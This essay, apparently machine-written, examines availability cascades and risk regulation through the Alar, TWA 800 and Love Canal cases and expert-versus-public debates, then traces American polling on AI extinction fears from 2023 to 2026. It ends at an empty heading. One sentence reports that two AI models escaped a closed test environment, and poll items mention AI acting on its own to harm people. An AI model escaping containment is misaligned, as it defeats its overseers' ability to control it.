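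The other large uncertainty was how strongly the chemical causes cancer. Risk assessors had to estimate what tiny doses would do to people from tests that fed animals very high doses. Most toxicologists accept high doses in such tests because a weak effect would otherwise be impossible to see in a few hundred animals, but the dose must not be so high that it changes how the animal's body works. According to the Los Angeles Times article *It's About Apples, and Growers' Attempt to Make Them Redder*, Uniroyal said this had happened in an early test of Alar, in which mice died at half their normal age and seemed dehydrated. ACSH made a similar complaint about a later test of UDMH, in which 80% of the male mice died early from poisoning rather than cancer.

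Many parents would want to avoid even the lowest estimated risk. By Kuran and Sunstein's figures, the NRDC had predicted between 4,700 and 6,200 cancers among American preschool children. If the risk was one in 250,000, the same children would have had about 80 to 100 cancers. Kuran and Sunstein agreed that this number was not trivial, though they also cited a United Nations panel that considered Alar harmless to people.

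Others have defended the warning more strongly. In a footnote, Kuran and Sunstein mention a 1998 newspaper article in which the scientists David Rall and Philip Landrigan argued that it was based on solid science. The journalist Elliott Negin has also argued that the danger was real. The apple growers sued CBS, which broadcast *60 Minutes*, and lost. The judge found that they could not prove the programme's statements false, which does not mean the statements were true.

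The EPA eventually classified Alar as a probable human carcinogen (Group B2) and withdrew the limits that had allowed traces of it in food. The classification supports the NRDC's claim that Alar could cause cancer, but not its estimate of how often, because a probable carcinogen can still cause very few cancers at the amounts people eat.

The estimates also concerned children who ate treated apples regularly, so one more glass of juice added almost nothing to a child's risk. Parents who rushed to throw it away were overreacting, even on the NRDC's figures. The case for taking Alar off the market was much stronger, since its benefits were mostly cosmetic and commercial, and the EPA had been considering a ban for years. Kuran and Sunstein thought there were cheaper ways to replace one farm chemical with another. That may be true, but efforts since 1984 to remove Alar without a public scare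 had not worked, and in May 1989 the EPA still expected a ban to take at least 18 months.

### TWA Flight 800

On 17 July 1996 a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Paris broke up and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 230 people on board. Rumours of a bomb or a missile spread quickly. Some people had seen a streak of light, which seemed to support the missile theory, but most of them had seen burning fuel from the aircraft after it exploded.

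President Bill Clinton set up a White House commission on aviation safety and security. It proposed extensive new protection against terrorism within 45 days, and within another month Clinton had signed most of its proposals into law. Kuran and Sunstein put the direct cost to taxpayers at $400 million a year and the total cost, including costs to passengers and companies, at more than $6 billion. Their footnote suggests that the total is also an annual figure.

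They used the crash as their example of a very fast cascade. But apart from mentioning wild rumours, they say almost nothing about how the fear spread from person to person. Many people may therefore have simply been reacting to the crash itself.

Kuran and Sunstein also wrote that the officials did not believe the terrorism theory and "simply pretended" to take it seriously, because denying it would have seemed callous. If true, this would be a clear example of feigned alarm, but they gave no source for it. Officials in the summer of 1996 may have been unsure. Investigators had not yet recovered most of the wreckage, and a sensible person could have thought a bomb unlikely and still wanted to prepare for one.

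When Kuran and Sunstein wrote, the cause of the crash was still officially unknown. In August 2000, after a four-year investigation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had exploded, most likely because of a short circuit in the wiring. Investigators had recovered more than 95% of the aircraft, examined every piece and found no sign of a bomb or missile. The board also criticised the design of the 747, in which equipment beneath the tank heated the vapour inside. In 2013, a group that still suspected a missile petitioned the board to reconsider. A new team of investigators reviewed the group's arguments and rejected them, as AVweb reported in *NTSB: No TWA Flight 800 Reconsideration*.

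The public had therefore feared the wrong danger. The new security measures could not have prevented a fuel-tank explosion, and other aircraft had the same fault. In December 1996, within five months of the crash, the board had warned about flammable vapour and asked for changes to design and operation.

On 11 September 2001, hijackers seized four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Kuran and Sunstein had argued that the 1996 measures might save no lives, and might even lead to more deaths, because security that made flying slower and more expensive would lead some people to drive instead. They noted that fatal accidents per mile flown had fallen by about 95% between 1960 and 1995. That is a good reason to prefer flying to driving, but past accidents are little help in predicting what terrorists will do next. Fear of terrorism against aircraft had seemed excessive in 1999,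 but the danger turned out to be very serious.

The measures failed to prevent the attacks. They may have deterred others without anyone knowing, because a terrorist who gives up on a plan because of airport security usually leaves no record. Kuran and Sunstein could still have been right that this package was a waste of money. But the case is no longer a simple story of panic about a minor risk, since people who were mistaken about the crash correctly believed that terrorists might attack airliners.

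### What three chosen cases can establish

The three cases leave little doubt that alarm can spread widely within weeks or months, and that governments and companies respond to it. A first-hand account from Love Canal also describes neighbours frightening each other. Evidence that anyone pretended to be afraid is much harder to find. Kuran and Sunstein show that officials had reasons to exaggerate, and that people who urged caution at Love Canal faced abuse. Such pressure makes feigning likely, but some people resist it. Carey's panel, for example, publicly rejected the reports of serious illness while Love Canal was on the television news almost every night.

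Private records from the time, such as letters, diaries or minutes of closed meetings, might show whether officials meant what they said in public, but Kuran and Sunstein cite none.

Kuran and Sunstein's choice of cases creates a different problem. They said they picked these three because the data seemed to illustrate costly regulation that resulted from cascades "rather than sound evidence". They added that their general argument did not depend on these examples, and that a reader who disagreed about one of them was disputing only their reading of that case.

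This is fair for the theory of how cascades work, since a cascade can also spread a true warning. But the examples cannot show how often cascades mislead people. Suppose a country has had 100 cascades of alarm, 90 of which spread true warnings. An author looking for three cases of excessive fear could find them among the other ten. The same author could have chosen the same three cases if 90 of the cascades had been false alarms, so readers could not tell from those cases how often the alarms were false.

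Kuran and Sunstein proposed shielding governments from public pressure. This would do more good if most cascades were mistaken than if most were right, because delaying the response to a real danger leaves people exposed to it. Kuran and Sunstein knew that cascades could be beneficial, but they did not estimate how often.

A fairer test would start with sudden rises in public alarm, chosen by a measure such as the number of news stories, regardless of whether the fear was justified. Researchers would then need to establish which rises were cascades and wait to find out which dangers were real. For Love Canal, the answer took more than thirty years and is still incomplete. The test would also have to include dangers that people ignored because everyone around them seemed calm, which are easy to overlook because they produce few headlines.

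## Who decides that a public fear is excessive

Officials could not have waited thirty years to learn what Love Canal had done to its residents. Kuran and Sunstein wanted to protect governments from public pressure while scientists checked whether an alarm was justified. They expected this to save lives as well as money, because a government that spends heavily on small dangers has less left for large ones. They cited an estimate that the United States could save another 60,000 lives a year without spending more. Rules on steering columns and space heaters cost about $100,000 per life saved, while rules on certain carcinogens cost well over $10 million.

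Somebody has to decide which dangers are small, and the proposals gave much of that job to experts. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and several colleagues later objected that such programmes would take political choices away from voters.

### Where the safeguards would act

Kuran and Sunstein's safeguards would interrupt a cascade at different points, from a campaigner's first false claim to the final regulation.

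| Safeguard | What it would interrupt | How far it had got by 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Product-disparagement laws | False claims that start a scare | Twelve states had passed them for food |
| Public risk-information site | People's reliance on each other for facts they can't check | New proposal |
| Peer review of agency science | Officials' reliance on weak studies | Many agencies were trying it |
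| Risk committee in Congress | Politicians' rush to pass a law | New proposal |
| Cost-benefit analysis | The habit of judging one danger in isolation | President Reagan had ordered it in 1981, and Congress was debating bills to require it |
| Stronger central regulatory office | Agencies' rush to issue a rule | A weaker office had existed since 1981 |
| Review by courts | Bad rules that get past everyone else | Judges could already strike down "arbitrary" rules |

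Ideally, an independent group similar to the publisher of *Consumer Reports* would run the proposed information website. The site would give a probability, or a range of probabilities, for each danger. A high-school student could understand the simplest page on Alar, and experts could click through to the details. Where scientists disagreed, the site would publish both sides. It would also show anonymous polls next to polls that were not anonymous, so that readers could see whether people were hiding their views. Someone worried about Alar on apples could look up the evidence instead of adopting the neighbours' opinion, and a doubter might learn that many others had doubts too.

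The congressional committee would rank dangers and have authority over both laws and spending. Kuran and Sunstein borrowed the phrase "strike when the iron is cold" to describe its purpose. The central office was the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews proposed regulations for the White House. The two wanted OIRA to set priorities across agencies, investigate frightening claims and publicise any errors it found. Nobody could expect judges to recognise a cascade, but judges could reject a rule if its costs were grossly out of proportion to its benefits, or if it created worse health risks than it removed. Similar reasoning had already helped defeat a proposal to require young children to fly in their own safety seats. An analysis suggested that the rule would lead to more deaths, because some families would drive instead.

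Some of these ideas made progress. In 2004 the White House told agencies to have outside experts review influential scientific findings before releasing them. OIRA kept its power to send rules back on cost-benefit grounds, and Sunstein ran the office from 2009 to 2012. Congress does not seem to have created the risk committee.

Kuran and Sunstein were more hesitant about product-disparagement laws, which let food producers sue people who spread falsehoods about their products. In favor of the laws, they argued that replies often fail to catch up with a scare, because news outlets compete to report it first and people who defend the product may lose their reputations. But they admitted that the threat of a lawsuit could also silence people who knew of a real danger. Their own view that many campaigners are sincere suggests that the laws would prevent few cascades, since the laws generally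 apply only to people who know that what they are saying is false. Texas beef producers lost their suit against the television host Oprah Winfrey, apparently because they could not show that she had knowingly said anything false.

Kuran and Sunstein thought their reforms would have helped in all three of their main cases. They were at least partly right about Love Canal, where peer review might have stopped the worthless chromosome study. They also thought a congressional committee could have shown that spending billions on waste dumps was indefensible, but the later studies of infants make that harder to accept.

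"Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" suggests that officials with better information could have reassured parents more forcefully about Alar. But without the public uproar, the EPA would not have corrected its estimate of how many apples growers sprayed, and officials might have reassured a calmer public more confidently with the wrong figure. The paper also predicts that cost-benefit analysis would reject most of the security measures that followed the crash of TWA 800. But an analyst in 1996 would have had no attack like those of September 2001 to include in the calculation.

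### The case against handing risk to experts

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein again argued that many public fears are mistakes and that politically independent experts should have more say. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, called this the "irrational weigher" model, in which people try to weigh costs against benefits but do it badly. They proposed that people are instead "cultural evaluators", who judge a danger partly by what it implies about the kind of society they want. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

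1. People's judgments about risk express their values about how to live together.
2. Experts have such values too, and these influence their judgments.
3. A law that treats a danger as serious or trivial therefore favours some people's idea of a good society over others'.
4. Voters should make that choice in a democracy, and they cannot do so if the officials who decide are insulated from them.

The theory of values came from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. They classified people by whether they prefer a hierarchical or an egalitarian society, and by whether they think individuals should look after themselves or rely on the community. Someone who admires free enterprise may doubt that factories are dangerous, because the danger would justify restricting business, while an egalitarian who already distrusts big business may readily believe they are.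 Kahan and his colleagues called this cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's cultural outlook.

*Cultural Cognition and Public Policy* (Kahan and Braman, 2005) reported a national survey of 1,800 Americans. People's worldviews predicted their worry about global warming, nuclear power and pollution better than their gender, race, income, education or political ideology did. Worldviews also predicted whether people thought gun control makes society safer, and those who thought so were more likely to worry about global warming and to believe that abortion is safe for women. These are separate factual questions, so this pattern would be strange if people had simply looked at the evidence on each.

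The survey shows a correlation, and it may overstate how much worldviews matter. People may have had the same political arguments in mind when they described their values and when they rated the dangers.

An experiment that Kahan and others published in 2017 gives better evidence that people's politics affect how they read data. In one version, participants saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 223 got better, compared with 107 of the 128 who did not use it. Those who used the cream did worse, since 75% of them improved compared with 84% of the others, but a hasty reader might conclude that the cream worked because 223 is more than 107. Fewer than half of the participants answered correctly, and people who were good with numbers did better.

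Other participants saw a similar table about gun-control laws and crime. When it showed that gun control had reduced crime, liberals who were good with numbers were much more likely to get the right answer than liberals who were not, but being good with numbers did not help conservatives. When the table showed the opposite, skill with numbers helped conservatives a great deal and liberals very little.

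The participants only had to say what the table showed, so their opinions about guns should not have mattered. Presumably they checked their first impression more carefully when they disliked it. They were not necessarily defending their group, since people may also double-check a result just because it surprises them.

There is less evidence about experts. Kahan and Braman cite work by the psychologist Paul Slovic, which found that worldviews help explain why toxicologists disagree about whether animal tests reliably show what causes cancer in people. The Alar dispute was partly about such tests. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006) makes the broader claim that cultural worldviews pervade expert judgments of risk as well as popular ones. But a disagreement among toxicologists about a hard question does not show that experts are as unreliable as everyone else, and values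 probably influence experts most where the evidence is weakest.

The step from values to law is also questionable. Suppose a man wants fewer factories and therefore believes that a nearby dump is poisoning children. Voters may decide whether to have fewer factories, but they can't decide by voting whether the dump is poisoning anyone. Kahan and Braman agree that such factual questions have true answers. But an official who dismisses the man's fear may also ignore his reasonable wish for fewer factories.

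Kahan also offered a defence of Sunstein's programme in *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, a 2005 post on the blog Balkinization. He suggested the best argument for the programme might be that talking about costs and benefits helps people avoid a fight over values. People who will never agree on what guns or factories stand for might still accept a policy if the government doesn't declare one side's way of life better.

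### Sunstein's reply

Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, accepted that groups fear different things but argued that these differences result from limited reasoning, because people pick up mistakes from those around them. In his view, officials should respect people's values, but "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact".

The two sides were closer than the exchange suggests. Kahan and Braman had described cultural commitments as "a kind of heuristic". They thought people trust others who share their values, and cited Kuran's work on preference falsification to explain why like-minded groups come to agree. This process is much like a local cascade. In *Precautions against What?* (2005), Sunstein had accepted that cultural predispositions sometimes determine which examples come to mind. So culture may influence which groups a cascade spreads through, and it may strengthen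 the differences between those groups as it spreads.

The two sides still disagreed about whether cultural beliefs come from careless thinking. If they do, people who think more carefully should be less divided and agree with experts more often. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Kahan summarised ten years of research that found the opposite. People who scored highest on tests of careful reasoning were the most divided about climate change, fracking and concealed handguns.

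This is good evidence against blaming those disputes on mental shortcuts, but many risks are different. In 2015 Kahan found that people who knew more science tended to agree with scientists about food colourings, mobile-phone radiation and, in the United States, genetically modified food, whatever their worldview. The risks that divide people can also change. Global warming was not especially divisive in the early 1990s, but in a 2016 Pew survey, 79% of liberal Democrats and only 15% of conservative Republicans believed that humans were causing it.

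Kahan's results weaken one argument for overruling the public, that people would agree with the experts if they had time to think. They don't refute Sunstein's claim that governments may ignore factual errors, because a false belief is still false even if someone reached it by thinking hard.

They also suggest that the risk-information site could backfire. In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2007) gave some people balanced information about nanotechnology, and those people became more divided along cultural and political lines than people who received none. Kahan and Braman had already argued that simply publishing sound evidence on such subjects was futile. They recommended presenting it in ways that people with different values could accept without giving up their commitments. A plain website might work well for a danger that has not become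 tied to cultural identity, such as a food additive.

### Dread, consent and fairness

People can also have good reasons to fear one danger more than another that kills just as many. Suppose mountain climbing and a leaking factory each kill ten people a year. The climbers chose the risk because they enjoy climbing, but the factory's neighbours did not choose theirs, and the factory's owners get most of the benefit. Someone could count the deaths correctly and still want the government to deal with the factory first. Slovic's research found that dread also affects how people judge a danger, including the fear that it could become a catastrophe.

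Kuran and Sunstein accepted much of this. They wrote that even if regulating bicycles would save more lives than regulating coal-fired power stations, the government need not start with bicycles. Stephen Breyer, a Supreme Court justice, had proposed a group of risk managers with the power to move money from small dangers to large ones. Kuran and Sunstein liked the idea but thought democratic priorities might rightly differ from an expert ranking.

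But they required that people's preferences survive reflection and rest on an accurate understanding of the facts. They also warned that a cascade can affect how much people dread a danger and whether they think they can control it. A resident who has heard for months that a dump is out of control may sincerely put great weight on the lack of control, even if engineers have already sealed the dump.

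Cost-benefit analysis often handles these concerns poorly. Analysts usually estimate how much people would pay to avoid a risk, for example from the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs. If workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, analysts value each life at $10 million. But the wage an adult accepts for a job may not show what a parent would accept for a risk that someone else imposes on a child. Analysts can also ask people directly, but some refuse to name a price, often because they reject the idea of buying and selling safety. Analysts typically leave these answers out, which excludes some of the people who disagree most with the method.

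In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic blames conflicts over risk on distrust of the people who manage it rather than public ignorance. If that is right, moving decisions further from the public could make people more suspicious even when the decisions improve. Kuran and Sunstein saw a similar problem with peer review and suggested choosing reviewers whom other scientists respect for their integrity, though the public would still have to believe that the reviewers had been honest.

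### Dangers with no accident statistics

Road-safety officials can count crashes before and after a new rule, but nobody can do this for catastrophes caused by advanced AI. If the first one were irreversible, nobody could use its lessons to prevent a second. A record without disasters is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a disaster were 10% a year, there would still be about a 35% chance of ten years without one.

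An invented example shows how this affects cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a safety rule costs $20 billion and makes a disaster that would kill 100 million people less likely. At $10 million per life, the disaster would cost $1,000 trillion, so the rule is worth adopting if it lowers the probability by more than 1 in 50,000. Some experts think it would lower the probability by 1 in 100 and others by 1 in a million. The expected benefit is therefore between $1 billion and $10 trillion, and the analysis doesn't settle whether to adopt the rule. It still helps by narrowing the experts' question to whether the reduction is larger than 1 in 50,000.

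Sunstein has proposed a different approach to potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. *Laws of Fear* includes an "anti-catastrophe principle" for them, which *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) develops. Officials may sometimes do best to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, an approach called maximin. In the example, the worst outcome with the rule, if it works, is a wasted $20 billion, and the worst outcome without it is 100 million deaths, so maximin favours the rule. This is a substantial exception to the idea that experts should discount fears they cannot support with numbers.

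Someone who followed maximin strictly would spend the $20 billion even if the chance of disaster were one in a trillion, so officials still need some reason to think the danger is real. Precautions also create risks, as Sunstein pointed out in 2005, so nobody can take precautions against everything. A rule that slowed down AI might also delay a medicine or a defence against a pandemic. If both choices could end in catastrophe, maximin no longer gives a clear answer. Sunstein therefore recommends it only in some circumstances and considers what would be lost by taking the precautions.

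A government also has reason to delay a risky project when the harm it might cause would be permanent, because it can approve the project later if new evidence is reassuring, but it can't undo a disaster. How much the delay is worth depends on whether anyone is likely to learn something useful in the meantime.

The other safeguards would also work less well for this kind of danger. Reviewers could catch a badly designed experiment or a faulty argument, but they could not supply the missing accident record. A website could honestly publish only a very wide range of probabilities. A judge would struggle to say whether a rule's costs were out of proportion to its benefits. Kuran and Sunstein noted in a footnote that where prediction is especially difficult, experts with scientific models can be more overconfident than ordinary people who understand how little they know. Their case for deferring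 to experts is therefore weakest for this kind of danger. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI also work for the companies that build it, so they have a stake in how others see the risk.

Public fear is still not a reliable guide to the probability of a disaster. The fear may come from a cascade, and polls that show broad support for AI rules measure what people want, not how likely a disaster is. But when experts' estimates differ by a factor of thousands, someone has to decide how much to give up to avoid a disaster that may never happen. That decision depends largely on values, and voters have a strong claim to make it.

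### When people are too calm

Kuran and Sunstein wanted their reforms both to restrain alarm and to leave officials free to tackle serious dangers that the public ignores. One of their examples was rape on a university campus. If people treat women who report it as promiscuous whiners, fewer women will come forward. Rape then seems rarer than it is, which makes the next victim even less likely to report it.

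Some of their safeguards could help end unwarranted calm about a risk. Cost-benefit analysis, for instance, helped persuade the American government to phase out lead in petrol. OIRA could investigate a neglected danger on its own initiative, and an anonymous poll on the website could show that many people were privately worried.

On the whole, though, the safeguards are better at stopping action than starting it. Disparagement laws punish false claims that a product is dangerous, but not false claims that it is safe. Courts spend far more time reviewing the rules agencies make than their failures to make rules. Each extra review delays action, which helps during a false alarm and does harm when the danger is real. The right balance depends on how bad each mistake would be. A government can repeal an unnecessary rule, even if it can't recover the money already spent, but it can't reverse an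 extinction.

A cascade of calm among expert advisers could also mislead insulated officials. A scientist who thinks that colleagues are underestimating a danger may keep quiet to avoid looking foolish. For a similar reason, Kuran and Sunstein recommended letting peer reviewers remain anonymous. Anonymity protects reviewers' reputations, but they may still copy each other. Officials could reduce copying by asking each expert for an estimate, with reasons, before any of them hears what the others think.

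## How expressed concern about AI rose, 2023 to 2026

In repeated polls, the share of Americans who said they worried about AI ending the human race fell from 2023 until late 2024, and by April 2026 it had only returned to its starting level. Attention to warnings about AI was fairly modest for three years, then grew enormously within about two days in September 2026.

### Warnings before September 2026

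In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking researchers to pause work on certain large AI systems for at least six months. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, left Google so he could speak freely about the risks. Later that month, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

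The next two and a half years were quieter, although people kept leaving AI companies over safety. In May 2024 OpenAI lost its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, who helped lead its safety research. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) suggests that much of the public took the departures for an internal company matter. OpenAI had dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, six months earlier.

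In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma left the safeguards team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that "the world is in peril". In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment.

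### Coxon's post

Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives".

The post had over 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* later that week. According to Axios, the post became far more explosive once Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. By mid-September, Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all called for slower development of advanced AI.

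Little of what Coxon said was new. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023, several by people more senior than Coxon, not counting the open letters of 2023. But Coxon's post drew roughly 18 times as many views as Leike's, which had 6.1 million, and 110 times as many as Sharma's, which had about 1 million in 48 hours.

These ratios are rough. One person who sees a post several times can add several views, so Lichtenberg was wrong to treat the total as over 100 million accounts. Sharma's count covers only two days, while Leike's may cover a much longer period. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

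### What politicians said

Within about 48 hours, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, an independent senator on the left, was already working on a bill to pause AI development. He also proposed a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and invited other senators to a briefing on the dangers. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

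The following week Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, said the country needed to "pump the brakes" until it had rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing (Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026)). Lichtenberg thought none of the earlier warnings had produced such a fast response from both parties. That seems right about the speed, but senators from both parties had already questioned Altman about the dangers of AI at a hearing in May 2023.

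On 14 September, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Though his tone had softened, he still told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

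### One question over three years

Polls are a better guide to how many people are worried than speeches or view counts, provided that the pollster keeps asking the same question. On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the first open letter, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It has repeated the question several times.

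| When people answered | Number of people | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 45% |

Concern had slipped a little when YouGov (2023) asked again that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that it was lowest at the end of 2024, at 36%. YouGov (2025) found it rising in the first half of 2025, and YouGov (2026) found it almost back at its original level. A poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of around four points, so the fall to 36% and the later recovery are too large to put down to chance, while the difference between 46% and 45% is within that margin. The share who were very concerned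 barely changed.

So the rise that needs explaining began well before Coxon's post, and until at least April 2026 it was a recovery from a dip.

Critics objected that the first poll asked about AI ending the human race right after a question about pausing AI development, which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 people on 7–11 April 2023, in which the question about a pause came later and people could first say that it was impossible for AI to end the human race. The result was again 46%. In 2026 the question about AI ending the human race came near the end of a long survey, after a list of other harms that AI might do, but the 2023 test suggests that this made little difference.

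It is harder to say what people mean by "concerned". Some may think AI will probably kill everyone, while others may only think it would be terrible if it did. In the second poll of April 2023, AI came fifth among nine possible causes of extinction. Nuclear weapons and world war each concerned 66% of people, a pandemic 53% and climate change 52%. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, so people evidently say they are concerned quite readily.

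People also become more worried when a pollster names a specific danger. In the same poll, 43% were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. Something similar may have happened in early 2026, when 41% told YouGov they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. That spring, 45% were concerned about AI ending it, although AI is itself a technology. The surveys were separate and the gap is small, so it could be due to chance.

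Although the total was stable, concern fell among young adults and rose among older ones. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Three years later, the figures were 43% and 44%. Each age group contained at most a few hundred people, but shifts of 17 and 14 points are probably real.

Younger adults became more negative about AI in general. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which came out before Coxon's post, reports that the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who said in a yearly survey that AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Their views seem to have worsened for reasons other than extinction. Three quarters of them expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs within ten years, up from 62% a year earlier.

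The share of all adults who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Answers to the question about extinction followed much the same pattern. Two pollsters asking different questions therefore both found that Americans became less worried about AI after 2023, then more worried again before September 2026.

### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals worried about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. These headline figures don't indicate whether people answered before or after 8 September, so they can't show that Coxon's post alarmed liberals.

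The gap may have opened late. In the April 2026 poll, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned, but the poll included so few people from each party that the four-point difference between Democrats and Republicans could easily be chance. Comparing parties could also hide a gap by ideology, because many Democrats call themselves moderates. Liberals may already have been more worried than other Democrats that spring.

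The parties had diverged earlier on AI in general. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. But 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned, so the parties differed mainly in how strongly they felt.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar divide in a poll taken on 18–21 September. In that poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is close to the 21-point gap Quinnipiac found in March, although the questions differ too much for a firm comparison.

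### Why the polls of 2026 disagree

News reports in September 2026 gave much higher figures for fear of extinction than 45%, but these came from other pollsters, who asked different questions. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) had described a poll by the magazine The Argument in June. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll that Public First ran for Politico days after Coxon's post. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, has the same title as the university's March report. The table also includes a poll that YouGov ran for Yahoo a year earlier, which SmarterArticles describes.

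| Poll | When | Who answered | What the pollster counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
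| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Most of the differences between these results are much more likely to come from the questions' wording than from changes in opinion. If the results were directly comparable, the three from 2026 would mean that fear of extinction had almost tripled in four months, and other results would mean that it had halved between October 2025 and June 2026. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they were somewhat concerned and tell The Argument that extinction was unlikely.

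The 63% in Politico's poll consists of 26% who called the risk moderate, 20% who called it significant and 17% who called it almost certain. Trump made his "hoax" remark in the middle of the three days of polling. Among people who voted in 2024, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Harris voters. About half of all respondents believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, while 26% thought such warnings were marketing, meant to make the products seem more powerful.

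A poll's answer options also affect how radical the public seems. When Public First offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% wanted to slow down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

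Broad support for a pause dates back to at least April 2023, when YouGov asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It tried three wordings of the question, and between 57% and 61% of respondents supported the pause each time.

The Argument's poll, taken before September, also asked voters which issues mattered most to them, and only 6% put AI in their top two. Although 27% thought AI would probably lead to human extinction, almost all of them (25% of the whole sample) left it out of their top two. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters who don't see it in their own lives.

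### The turn against data centres

Americans had meanwhile turned against data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Lichtenberg cites Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup, three organisations that track opinion on data centres. All three dated the change to February and March 2026, when opinion moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition.

Quinnipiac's own figures fit this account. In its March poll, people opposed an AI data centre in their community by 65% to 24%, though the poll doesn't show when that majority formed. Opposition seems to have remained high. By September, polls by Gallup and by YouGov for The Economist had put it at 71% or more, higher than opposition to a nuclear plant, and 64% of people told Reuters/Ipsos that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing.

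Local opponents got results. According to Lichtenberg, they blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Over the summer the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new projects.

Not all of this opposition can be counted as fear of AI itself. Quinnipiac asked opponents about three possible reasons, and 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Electricity costs and water use are enough reason to oppose any large building nearby, even one unrelated to AI. But the list didn't include AI's wider dangers, so the poll didn't measure how many opponents also had those in mind.

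### How far opinion moved in September

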